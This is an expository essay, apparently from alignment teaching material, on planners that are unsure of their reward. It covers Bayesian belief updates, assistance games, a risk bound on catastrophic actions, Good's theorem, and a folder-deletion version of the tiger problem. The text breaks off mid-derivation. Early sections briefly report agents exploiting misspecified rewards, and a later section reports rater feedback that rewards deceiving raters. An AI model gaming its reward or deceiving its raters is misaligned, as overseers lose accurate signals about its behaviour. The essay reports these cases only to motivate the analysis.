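# Why an Optimal Planner That Is Unsure of Its Reward Should Explore Safely

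## What the claim says and the planning model behind it

A reward function scores each step of an agent's behaviour, and a planning agent is a program that chooses actions to maximise the expected total score. Most textbook planners are given their reward function at the start. But the people who build real systems often cannot write down the reward they have in mind, so AI safety researchers study planners that treat the true reward function as unknown. Such a planner assigns a probability to each of several candidate reward functions and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in.

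In early 2024 Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed these planners in his graduate course on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He claimed that an agent that plans optimally while unsure of its reward will, in principle, explore safely and with direction. It will avoid any action that would be catastrophic under a reward function it finds plausible, and it will gather information about the reward efficiently. Grosse named two obstacles to turning this into a practical guarantee. The first is misspecification. The agent may leave the true reward function out of its candidates, give it far too little probability, or wrongly model how it produces evidence. The second is that the guarantee may not hold under approximate inference, which an agent needs for problems of realistic size.

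The claim is limited to plausible reward hypotheses because one can invent a reward function that makes almost any action, including doing nothing, a disaster. An agent that refused every conceivable disaster would have no acceptable option. An optimal planner instead weighs the disasters. An action is catastrophic under a hypothesis if it lowers the best return still achievable under that hypothesis by at least some large amount C. The hypothesis counts as plausible here when its probability times C exceeds the return lost by checking first or holding back. The claim therefore allows some risk, which an inequality called the risk bound limits.

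Benjamin Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) illustrate the intuition with King Midas. The king asks a genie to make everything he touches turn to gold, and the genie grants the wish literally, so his food, his water and finally his daughter turn to gold. Van Roy reads this as the genie optimising an inaccurate specification. The story could have gone well if the genie had been aware of its uncertainty about the king's wishes and had asked, before doing much damage, "are you really sure? even food?" Asking is worth the moment it takes because a wrong guess about food would kill the king.

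Wording the wish more carefully would not have been a reliable fix. Van Roy describes a world with three states: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. The agent can reach the goal only from the stepping stone, and after each visit to the goal it spends a very long time back in the common state. Suppose a designer gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal. An agent that maximises the designer's reward stays on the stone for ever. It earns M/20 per step under that reward but −1 under the true one, the worst average possible in this world. Van Roy finds the same pattern in an agent that learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from people's choices between stretches of play. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stalled at the top. A single best guess at the reward can be close to right and still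 produce the worst possible behaviour, which is a reason for the agent to keep considering other candidate rewards while it acts.

### How an unknown reward becomes hidden state

The standard model of step-by-step decision-making is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in a state s, and the agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a). The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

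In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on what is hidden, and uses them to compute a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. The belief contains all the information from the agent's past that is relevant to its future, so the agent can plan from the belief alone. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) point out in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can always see its own belief. A POMDP is therefore an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, although treating it this way does not make it easier to solve.

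The hidden part of the state can be the reward function instead of a physical fact such as a robot's position. Let θ stand for one reward hypothesis, and pair every world state s with every θ, so that each state of the enlarged problem is a pair (s, θ). The agent sees s but not θ. A world with 100 states and five hypotheses becomes a POMDP with 500 states. The reward is now R(s, a, θ), a known function of a partly hidden state. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) contrasts POMDPs, where the reward function is fixed and known, with problems where the task is uncertain. The pairing lets a POMDP represent that uncertainty, because the agent knows the reward for each action under every θ but doesn't know which θ is true.

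The model then holds θ fixed. The agent's actions change the state s according to P(s′ | s, a) and can change the agent's belief about θ, but they cannot change θ itself. This simplifies the model, but it also assumes that people's preferences do not drift and that the agent cannot make its task easier by changing what the person wants.

What remains is to update the belief, and Bayes' rule does this. Write b(θ) for the probability the agent gives to θ, and L(o | θ) for the probability of a clue o if θ were true, given the action just taken and the state it led to. After the clue the new belief is

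b′(θ) = L(o | θ) b(θ) / Σ_η L(o | η) b(η)

where η runs over all the hypotheses and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a genie with two hypotheses, that Midas means everything literally (probability 0.7) and that he means metal and stone but not food (0.3). The genie asks about food. Suppose a king who meant it literally would answer "no, not food" 5% of the time, through a slip or a change of heart, and a king who did not would answer so 90% of the time. Once the genie hears that answer, the narrower wish has probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 89%. If both kings were equally likely to give the answer, the belief would not have moved from 30%. A clue teaches the agent about θ only when its probability depends on θ.

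### The Bellman equation over beliefs

An equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman ties the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, writes it with the world state and the belief side by side. With the reward unknown, it becomes

V(s, b) = maxₐ { Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a, θ) + γ Σₒ P(o | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) }

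On the left, V(s, b) is the highest expected return the agent can get when the world is in state s and its belief is b. The maximum is over the actions available to the agent. The sum over θ is the immediate reward averaged over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, so a hypothesis with probability 5% under which the action gives a reward of −1,000 contributes −50 to the average. The sum over o covers everything the agent might see next, including the new world state s′. P(o | s, b, a) is the probability the agent assigns to seeing o, which is also an average over the hypotheses. V(s′, b′) is the highest expected return from the new state with the new belief.

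MIT's lecture slides *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025) describe a maze in which one arm of a T-junction holds a reward of +100 and the other −100. The agent does not know which is which, but a map elsewhere in the maze shows it. Consider a smaller version in which reading the map takes one step, entering an arm takes another, and γ is 0.9. If both arms are equally likely to hold the +100, entering one without reading the map is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 100 = 0. Reading the map earns nothing immediately, but the agent can then always choose the right arm and collect 100, so reading it is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the left arm instead has a 51% chance of holding the +100, a planner that acts on its most probable hypothesis goes left for an expected 2 points and never reads the map.

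The 90 points come from the belief b′ in the last term. A common shortcut leaves out b′ by assuming that everything hidden will become visible after the next step, whatever the agent does. Standing still in the maze is then also worth 90, so the planner has no reason to prefer reading the map. Under the full equation, standing still is worth 81, the value of reading the map one step later.

A free clue that does not change the world cannot lower the agent's expected return. This is because the optimal value over a finite number of steps is a convex function of the agent's belief, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report, meaning that its graph curves upwards. The beliefs that a clue might produce, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is, average out to its current belief. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average. The amount by which the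 clue raises the expected return is the value of information. If the agent at the junction had to enter an arm at once, a free look at the map would be worth 100 points, the difference between a certain 100 and a gamble with an expected return of 0.

So the designer doesn't need to add a reward for exploring. Many practical learning algorithms do add one, called an exploration bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a second reward, on top of the task's own, that draws the agent to unfamiliar states and actions. The bonus changes the reward function, and if it persists, it can pull the final policy away from the best one. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) say bonuses are popular because common algorithms do not otherwise account for the value of information. They also describe a known failure in which an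 agent rewarded for seeing things it could not predict keeps watching a television that changes channels at random. The belief equation gives that television no value, because no picture on it would improve a later choice.

The same reasoning determines when an optimal planner should stop exploring. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a caterpillar that hatches on a weed with a sure meal and must decide whether to spend energy travelling to a neighbouring bush, which has better food one time in ten. The optimal policy is to check the bush if the caterpillar gives enough weight to the future, but to stay and eat, without learning what the bush holds, if it discounts the future steeply. An optimal planner leaves a question unanswered, including one about its reward, when it expects to lose more by finding the answer than it would gain from knowing it.

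### Whether the agent ever sees its reward

In Bayesian reinforcement learning, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues survey, the agent usually sees its reward after each action, so it can learn what an action is worth by trying it. This is a sensible way to learn about a slot machine, but a poor way to learn about an action that might be catastrophic, because the agent would discover the damage only by causing it.

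An agent can also earn a reward without seeing it. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent must push a button, and take a penalty for doing so, before it can observe its reward. The reward counts whether or not the button is on. In other versions, the agent can ask a human expert. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classes the problem as hopeless if the reward never becomes observable. This is true for an agent that can learn only from the reward signal, so the agent needs a different source of evidence about θ.

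In an assistance game, that source is a person. A human and a machine act in the same world and share one reward function, whose parameter θ only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formulated this as a game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from a prior distribution that both players know. At every step, both see the world state, choose an action and observe the other's action. The machine's policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions, which does not include rewards. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit the introduction of assistance games jointly to the 2016 paper and to earlier work by Fern and colleagues (2014) on "hidden-goal MDPs". Fern's group modelled the human as part of the environment, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled her as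 a player, who may have reasons to teach.

They also proved that every such game has a matching single-agent POMDP, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and reward hypothesis. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ. The proof lets the human and machine agree on a joint plan in advance, which the paper concedes is not feasible in reality. Laidlaw and colleagues use a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues, which takes the human's policy as given. The machine's task is then a POMDP of the kind set out above, in which the human's behaviour, such as answering a question or reaching for the off switch, provides clues about θ.

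In an example from the 2016 paper, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ anywhere from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot assumes she makes the two items worth most to her, without considering how her choice will affect its own. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each instead, the robot would conclude that θ is one half and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She would lose 0.02 on her own turn but gain 4.1 on the robot's.

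She therefore has a reason to depart from the behaviour the robot expects, and a robot that misinterprets her will draw the wrong conclusion even if it observes her action correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states more generally that the change in the machine's belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action observed. In the notation above, L(o | θ) is a model of a person, so the genie's calculation was only as accurate as its estimates of how kings answer questions.

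Assistance games are the more important case for alignment, because machines seldom receive what people care about as a number, and any number they do receive is somebody's measurement. Today's chat assistants learn in part from human ratings of their answers, and Laidlaw and colleagues observe that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful behaviour, which rewards deception. In an assistance game, the machine's score depends on the true θ, so approval from a misled rater does not raise it. Better optimisation does not fix a faulty objective. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that more capable systems will exploit the gap between the stated and intended goals more effectively, and that people will use them where more is at stake.

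The problem is still hard to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. It gives efficient algorithms that approach 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the value of the best joint policy, and proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

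The claim doesn't cover two familiar kinds of agent. The first has a fixed, known reward function. It gives one θ probability 1, and Bayes' rule can never change that. Information about the reward is worth nothing to it, so the genie that is certain of the wish has no reason to ask about food. Such an agent may still explore, but only to learn how the world works. The second follows its current best guess but occasionally picks an action at random, ignoring its belief about the reward and therefore the possible losses. If it acts at random on one step in a hundred and has ten actions to choose from, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of randomly picking any particular disastrous action, and about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand steps.

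## One risky action and a question that can be asked first

A household robot is tidying a study and finds a stack of papers on the floor. It can shred the papers, leave them where they are, or ask their owner about them. Under most of the robot's reward hypotheses, the papers are rubbish and shredding them earns g points. Under one hypothesis, with probability p, the stack is the only copy of a manuscript and shredding it loses C points. Leaving the papers earns 0. Asking loses c points because it interrupts the owner, who always answers correctly. Asking would be worth less if the owner sometimes answered wrongly. After asking, the robot shreds the papers only if they are rubbish.

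The expected returns are:

- shredding at once: (1 − p)g − pC
- asking first: (1 − p)g − c
- leaving the papers: 0

If the papers are rubbish, the planner gains g whether it shreds them at once or asks first. Asking always reduces the reward by c, while shredding without asking reduces it by C with probability p. Asking is therefore better than shredding at once when pC > c, that is, when p > c/C. Asking is better than leaving the papers when (1 − p)g > c, that is, when p < 1 − c/g. If the owner cannot answer, shredding is better than leaving the papers when p < g/(g + C).

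If g is 10, C is 1,000 and c is 1, the robot asks whenever p is between 0.1% and 90%. If it could not ask, it would shred only when p was below about 1%.

| Probability of a manuscript | Shred at once | Ask first | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.50 | 9.00 | 0 | Shred |
| 0.5% | 4.95 | 8.95 | 0 | Ask |
| 2% | −10.20 | 8.80 | 0 | Ask |
| 50% | −495 | 4 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | −949.50 | −0.50 | 0 | Leave |

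If the robot could not ask, it would take the risky action when p is 0.5%. When p is 2%, it would leave the papers on the floor and give up a nearly certain 10 points. Asking first is better in both cases. The range of p in which asking is best shrinks as the penalty for asking, c, increases, and it disappears when c reaches gC/(g + C), or 9.90 points.

The same arithmetic has been in the medical literature for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor who can withhold a treatment, order a test or treat at once. It derives two probabilities of disease: the doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. For a doctor who has no test, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the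 benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1,000, the doctor should treat only if disease is more than 99% likely. This matches the robot's limit of about 1% on p, the chance that acting is wrong.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting. The formula assumes that the size of a loss does not depend on its probability. If a designer gives the manuscript a low value because the robot will probably never encounter one, and then lets the robot multiply that value by p, the designer has discounted the loss twice.

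### What makes a hypothesis plausible

In this case a hypothesis is plausible enough to justify a question when its probability is above c/C, so the answer depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. A 0.5% chance that the papers matter is a reason to ask before an action that could lose 1,000 points, where the threshold is 0.1%, but not before one that could lose 100, where the threshold is 1%.

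The rule compares expected values, so it differs from planning for the worst case. If p were above zero, however small, a worst-case planner would refuse to shred the papers without asking. A risk-averse planner, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, would fall between the two.

Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, built an agent on nearly the same rule. Their agent does not know how its world works or what its rewards are, but it can ask an expert which action to take. It computes how much worse each action is than the best one under each model it considers possible, then averages each action's losses over its belief to get the action's Bayes risk. The agent asks the expert when even the least risky action has an expected loss greater than the penalty for asking.

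Shredding has an expected loss of pC, and leaving the papers has an expected loss of (1 − p)g. Under the rule, the robot asks when both losses exceed c, which happens exactly when p is between 0.1% and 90%. In longer problems the rule is only an approximation, because it assumes that all uncertainty about the model will vanish after the next action. A similar shortcut made standing still in the T-shaped maze look as good as reading the map. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that without questions their agent would never deliberately act to learn about the model.

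*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a different idea of plausibility to guardrails, which are checks that block an agent's dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One unknown member is right. Averaging their predictions of harm could mislead if that member is in the minority, but the highest prediction must be at least as high as the correct one. Since real theories are not equally credible, the paper's rule selects the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data, this prediction will be at least as high as the true chance of harm, provided the true theory started with a probability above zero.

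The guardrail can be much stricter than the planner about shredding the papers. Suppose shredding has a 0.1% chance of doing accidental harm under the ordinary hypothesis and is certain to do harm under the manuscript hypothesis. Once the manuscript hypothesis reaches a probability of slightly under 0.1%, it has the larger product, and the guardrail's estimate of the risk jumps from 0.1% to 100%. The calculation ignores the benefit of a tidy floor. This suits a safety check, which has to work without relying on the agent's judgement of what is worthwhile. An optimal planner has to weigh the benefit too, so it accepts some risk.

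### The risk bound

How much risk it accepts has a limit, and the limit applies to agents that take many actions under many hypotheses. The derivation starts with a single hypothesis θ, taken as true. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return achievable from state s under θ. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage of the action:

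A(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

An advantage is never positive, because no action is better than the best one. If the papers are a manuscript, leaving them has an advantage of 0, asking −1 and shredding −1,000.

The regret of a policy under θ is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible. It equals the expected total of everything the policy throws away, step by step:

regret under θ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × (−A(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

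This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) counts among the most basic tools for analysing learning algorithms. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the lemma to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002), and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it in a few lines. The expected advantage at step t is the expected value of Rₜ + γV\*(sₜ₊₁) − V\*(sₜ), where Rₜ is the reward at that step. When we multiply this by γᵗ and sum over all steps, every V\* term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves the policy's expected return minus V\*(s₀), the best return from the starting state, which is the regret with its sign reversed.

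The factor γᵗ discounts every loss back to the start of the run, and an action counts as catastrophic if its discounted loss is at least C. If γ is 0.99, a loss at step 100 counts for about 37% of its size, so a loss of about 2,700 points at that step counts as 1,000. An agent that discounts the future steeply therefore has less reason to avoid disasters that come late.

No term in the sum is negative, so good behaviour afterwards cannot cancel the loss from a catastrophic action. Any run that contains such an action has a total loss of at least C. If P(θ) is the probability that the policy ever takes a catastrophic action when θ is true, the policy's regret under θ is at least C × P(θ).

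The next step averages over the hypotheses, using the belief b(θ) with which the agent starts. An optimal planner maximises its expected return under this belief. The best return achievable under each θ does not depend on what the planner does, so maximising expected return is the same as minimising expected regret. The planner's expected regret is therefore no greater than that of any other available policy. In particular, it is no greater than ρ, the expected regret of some cautious alternative. Putting the two facts together gives

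C × Σ_θ b(θ) P(θ) ≤ ρ, and so Σ_θ b(θ) P(θ) ≤ ρ/C

The sum is the chance of a catastrophic action by the agent's own beliefs, and the risk bound limits it to ρ/C.

Asking first gives the robot a regret of 1 point in either case, because it earns 9 instead of 10 if the papers are rubbish and −1 instead of 0 if they are a manuscript. With ρ = 1 and C = 1,000, the bound is 0.1%, which is exactly the highest risk at which the robot will shred without asking. If the robot cannot ask, its cautious alternative is to leave the papers, which has an expected regret of (1 − p)g. The bound is then just under 1%, which is again the highest risk at which the robot will shred. No smaller bound could hold for every problem, because the planner reaches the bound in this one.

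A person who owns a manuscript cares less about the average over hypotheses than about what happens if the manuscript hypothesis is true. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so each one separately is at most ρ/C. Dividing by b(θ) gives

P(θ) ≤ ρ / (C × b(θ))

If the robot assigns a 5% probability to the papers being a manuscript, the chance that it destroys a real manuscript is at most 2%. If it assigns 0.05%, the formula gives 200%, which sets no limit. In that case the robot shreds the papers without asking, so if they are a manuscript, it is certain to destroy them.

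### What the bound needs

Caution is the better choice at a low risk of error only if asking or waiting loses far fewer points than the mistake would. If it would lose 500 points, perhaps because the owner is unreachable for months and the papers block a fire exit, the bound on acceptable risk rises to 50%. Large gains also raise the bound when there is nobody to ask, because the agent gives them up by holding back. If an action would gain 900 points when right and lose 1,000 when wrong, the agent will accept a risk of nearly 50%.

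The agent must also have given the truth a reasonable probability from the start. The average version of the bound holds under the agent's own beliefs, which may be badly wrong. The version for a single hypothesis weakens as b(θ) shrinks and gives no guarantee when b(θ) is zero. Even a high prior on the truth will not help if the agent's model of how the evidence arises is wrong, because P(θ) is calculated assuming that the clues behave as the agent's model of θ predicts.

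Planning errors raise the bound. If a planner's expected return is δ below the optimum, its expected regret can be as high as ρ + δ, and the bound becomes (ρ + δ)/C. A shortfall of 5 points raises the robot's limit from 0.1% to 0.6%. The increase depends on the size of the error relative to C. A planner accurate to within 1% of the whole range of returns, here about 10 points, may accept up to eleven times as much risk as a perfect one.

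Rare errors can still do much damage. Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent that makes a nearly optimal choice at each step, except for a small probability of failing. Their proof assumes that after a failure, the agent falls into a state with the lowest possible reward and never leaves. With a 1% chance of failure per step and γ at 0.99, that outcome gets about half the weight in the guarantee. They expect real performance to be much better because most problems have no such inescapable state, but problems with catastrophic actions often do have one.

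The points lost to caution also add up over a long run. Suppose the robot meets a thousand stacks, each with slightly less than a 0.1% chance of being a manuscript, and the answer about one reveals nothing about the others. Asking about any one stack is not worth the interruption, so the robot shreds them all and has about a 63% chance of destroying at least one manuscript. This is consistent with the bound, because asking about every stack would lose 1,000 points in total, which makes the bound ρ/C equal to 1. If one answer covered all the stacks, ρ would be 1 point and the bound for the whole job would be 0.1%.

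It therefore matters whether answers carry over to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both when the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) interprets a sum of losses like the one above as the total irreversible damage. Learning algorithms are usually judged by whether average regret per step goes to zero, but that standard would allow total damage to grow without limit. The paper therefore requires the total itself to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer.

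### Good's theorem

The bound relies on the planner choosing to ask when doing so gives up little enough reward. It will, because a free clue never lowers its expected return, as the maze illustrated, so a question is worth asking whenever the clue's value exceeds the reward given up. Philosophers call the result about free clues Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms found a version of the idea in two unpublished manuscript pages Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and notes that L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954.

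The convexity argument for free clues is one way to prove the theorem, but Good's own proof needs only sums. Suppose an agent can act now or see the result of a free test first. For each action a and each result e, let G(e, a) be the probability of e multiplied by the expected return of a once the agent knows e. An agent that chooses now must pick one action for all the results, so the best it can get is

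maxₐ Σₑ G(e, a)

An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result, and gets

Σₑ maxₐ G(e, a)

The second quantity cannot be smaller, since the agent could ignore the result and take the same action every time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing between tax regimes to maximise total income. If it gives each state the regime best for that state, the national total cannot be lower than under any single regime. The gain is zero when one action is best whatever the result, and positive otherwise.

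A free answer is worth the smaller of pC and (1 − p)g to the robot. This is 5 points when p is 0.5% and 9.80 points when p is 2%. The value peaks at 9.90 points, when p makes shredding and leaving equally good, and falls towards zero as the robot approaches certainty either way.

These are averages over what the agent expects to learn, so a particular answer can still do harm. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a racing tip may lead a bettor to back a losing horse even though listening to it was rational.

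Good's proof also depends on several assumptions. The test must use no resources, including time, and must not make the agent miss other opportunities. It must not change the facts or the available actions. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it works, so it can't be used when it is needed. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Someone who expected to misread the result, or to act against their own conclusions, could have good reason not to run the test.

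A planner that solves the belief equation exactly meets the last condition, because the equation assumes correct updating and the best choice at every later step. The designer should check whether a question leaves the world unchanged, particularly when it goes to a person who may be about to switch the machine off. The theorem does not require conclusive evidence. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves for tests that only shift the probabilities, and shows that the theorem holds more generally for an agent that trusts its future beliefs. If such an agent learned only that it would later give a claim a probability of 70%, it would give the claim 70% now.

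Philosophers have found cases in which the theorem fails. In Ahmed and Salow's main example, an unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A person who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step either side. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of these three are even. Looking therefore always makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" seem twice as likely as the right one. If she can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar if it wins, she will buy the losing bet after looking, and she knows this in advance. The example works only if she cannot tell exactly what evidence she has received, because otherwise she could work out the position from it. An agent in a POMDP always knows which observation it received, so the problem cannot arise inside the model, though it could arise in a real machine whose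 designers had modelled its sensors wrongly.

The theorem can also fail under other theories of choice. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a belief that a probability lies somewhere between 10% and 40%, under the plausible decision rules for such agents. Skyrms describes a failure for evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it would be evidence of. In his example, a closed box contains a million dollars only if a predictor expected the player to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look inside, because she knows that after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and that would be evidence that the closed box was empty. The risk bound assumes precise probabilities and ordinary expected returns, so neither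 result affects it, but both matter for planners built on different principles.

### Whether the hypotheses share a unit

The most serious difficulty with the calculation is that it adds up rewards from different hypotheses, which makes sense only if a point means the same under each of them. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best under it, so we can't infer the right multiple from a person's behaviour, even if that behaviour is perfectly rational. But the planner's decision depends on the multiple. If the manuscript hypothesis has a probability of 0.05%, the robot shreds without asking. If every reward under that hypothesis is then multiplied by ten, including the penalty for asking, the robot asks first, even though the order of the three actions under it and the proportions between their rewards haven't changed.

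Philosophers have studied the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by wellbeing per person. If the two theories are scaled so that changes in a world with one inhabitant count equally under both, total utilitarianism determines almost every real choice about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people. If they are scaled to match in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants instead, average utilitarianism determines almost all of these choices. Both results hold even for a person who thinks the other theory much more likely.

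One response is to rescale the theories by a fixed statistical rule. Range normalisation gives the best option a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0 under every theory. Variance normalisation gives the options' values the same spread under every theory, and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively prefers it. The aim is to give equally probable theories an "equal say" in what the person does.

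Treating the stakes as equal under every hypothesis can be dangerous when a robot might cause a catastrophe. Range normalisation over the three options for the papers makes destroying the manuscript exactly as bad as failing to tidy away rubbish. The robot then shreds without asking until the probability of the manuscript hypothesis reaches about 9%, up from the original threshold of 0.1%. The paper argues against normalising within a single decision, partly because this prevents any decision from having higher stakes under one theory than under another. It recommends normalising over all the decisions an agent might face, but concedes that this is much harder in practice.

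Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, identifies another problem with avoiding comparisons between theories. Suppose an agent considers two theories equally likely and knows that forthcoming news will raise the probability of one of them to 60%. After the news, it must choose between a safe option, worth 4 under both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 under the theory that has become more likely and 1 under the other. Range and variance normalisation both treat the possible gain of 1 and the possible loss of 3 as equal, so the agent takes the risky option. Before the news arrives, that plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under either theory, which is worse than the 4 it would get by always choosing the safe option. Gustafsson also thinks that exchange rates between moral theories look arbitrary, and his argument against doing without them does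 not supply one.

Reward hypotheses are often easier to compare than moral theories. Tarsney (2018) argues in *Intertheoretic value comparison* that theories with enough principles in common can be compared precisely, and that the hard cases don't give us a general reason to reject hedging between theories. The robot's hypotheses concern one owner and differ only about one stack of papers. Anything they have in common can serve as the unit of comparison, and the penalty for asking a question is a natural candidate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give this penalty the same value in every model. A loss of 1,000 then means that the owner would put up with a thousand interruptions to save the manuscript, and a designer can ask her whether she would. The method is less reliable when the hypotheses also differ about how much she minds interruptions.

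A common unit does not limit how large a loss can be. As C grows, the threshold c/C falls, and the planner has to consider increasingly far-fetched hypotheses. A loss of a trillion points with a probability of one in a billion adds 1,000 points to the expected loss, as much as the certain destruction of the manuscript. If no question can settle such a hypothesis, it may determine the robot's decision, unless leaving the papers would be just as disastrous under an equally far-fetched hypothesis. The choice then depends on the ratio between two guesses for which there is hardly any evidence. With infinitely many hypotheses, the expected loss may not even be finite. For example, if the first has a probability of 1/2 and a loss of 2, the next 1/4 and 4, the next 1/8 and 8, and so on, each adds 1 to the total. Normalisation does not solve the problem because, as Gustafsson points out, a theory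 with no upper or lower limit on value has no best or worst possible option to use as a fixed point.

The usual remedy is to limit the range of rewards. If every reward lies between −10 and 10 and γ is 0.99, no loss can exceed 20/(1 − 0.99), or 2,000 points. A hypothesis with a probability below 0.05% can then never justify a 1-point question by itself, although many such hypotheses together still might. But the limits imply that nothing the robot could do would be worse than 2,000 interruptions, a value judgement that an owner with a small child in the house would reject.

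## Two doors and unreliable clues

The owner of the papers always answered correctly, so one question was enough. Most evidence about what people want is less reliable, and an agent that depends on it has to decide how many clues to collect before it acts. The usual example is the tiger problem, which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman adapted in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. A person stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. She can open a door or listen, and what she hears points to the correct side 85% of the time. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets the reward at +10, the penalty for meeting the tiger at −100 and the penalty for listening at −1.

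The same puzzle works with a hidden reward function in place of a hidden tiger. Suppose an assistant program has to delete one of two folders, A or B. The owner wants one of them gone, and the other holds the only copy of her current work. If she wants A gone, deleting A earns 10 points and deleting B loses 100. If she wants B gone, the rewards are reversed. She is away, so the assistant can only ask her colleagues. It loses 1 point for each question, and each colleague independently gives the right answer 85% of the time.

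### Counting the clues

The assistant starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%. If the first colleague says A, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the owner wants A gone to 0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15), or 85%. If a second colleague agrees, it rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97.0%, and a third matching answer raises it to 99.5%. If the second colleague says B instead, the two answers cancel and the probability returns to 50%.

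Each answer for A multiplies the odds on A by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each answer for B divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on the lead, which is the number of answers for A minus the number for B. Six answers for A and four for B give A a probability of 97.0%, the same as two for A and none for B.

### When to stop asking

Take a single deletion, with no discounting, after which the episode ends. If the assistant deletes the folder it favours and has a probability e of being wrong, its expected return is 10 − 110e, because a mistake turns +10 into −100. The value of asking again depends on what the next colleague might say. At a lead of two, the next answer raises the lead to three with probability 82.9% and lowers it to one with probability 17.1%. If V(k) is the best expected return at a lead of k, then

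V(2) = −1 + 0.829 V(3) + 0.171 V(1)

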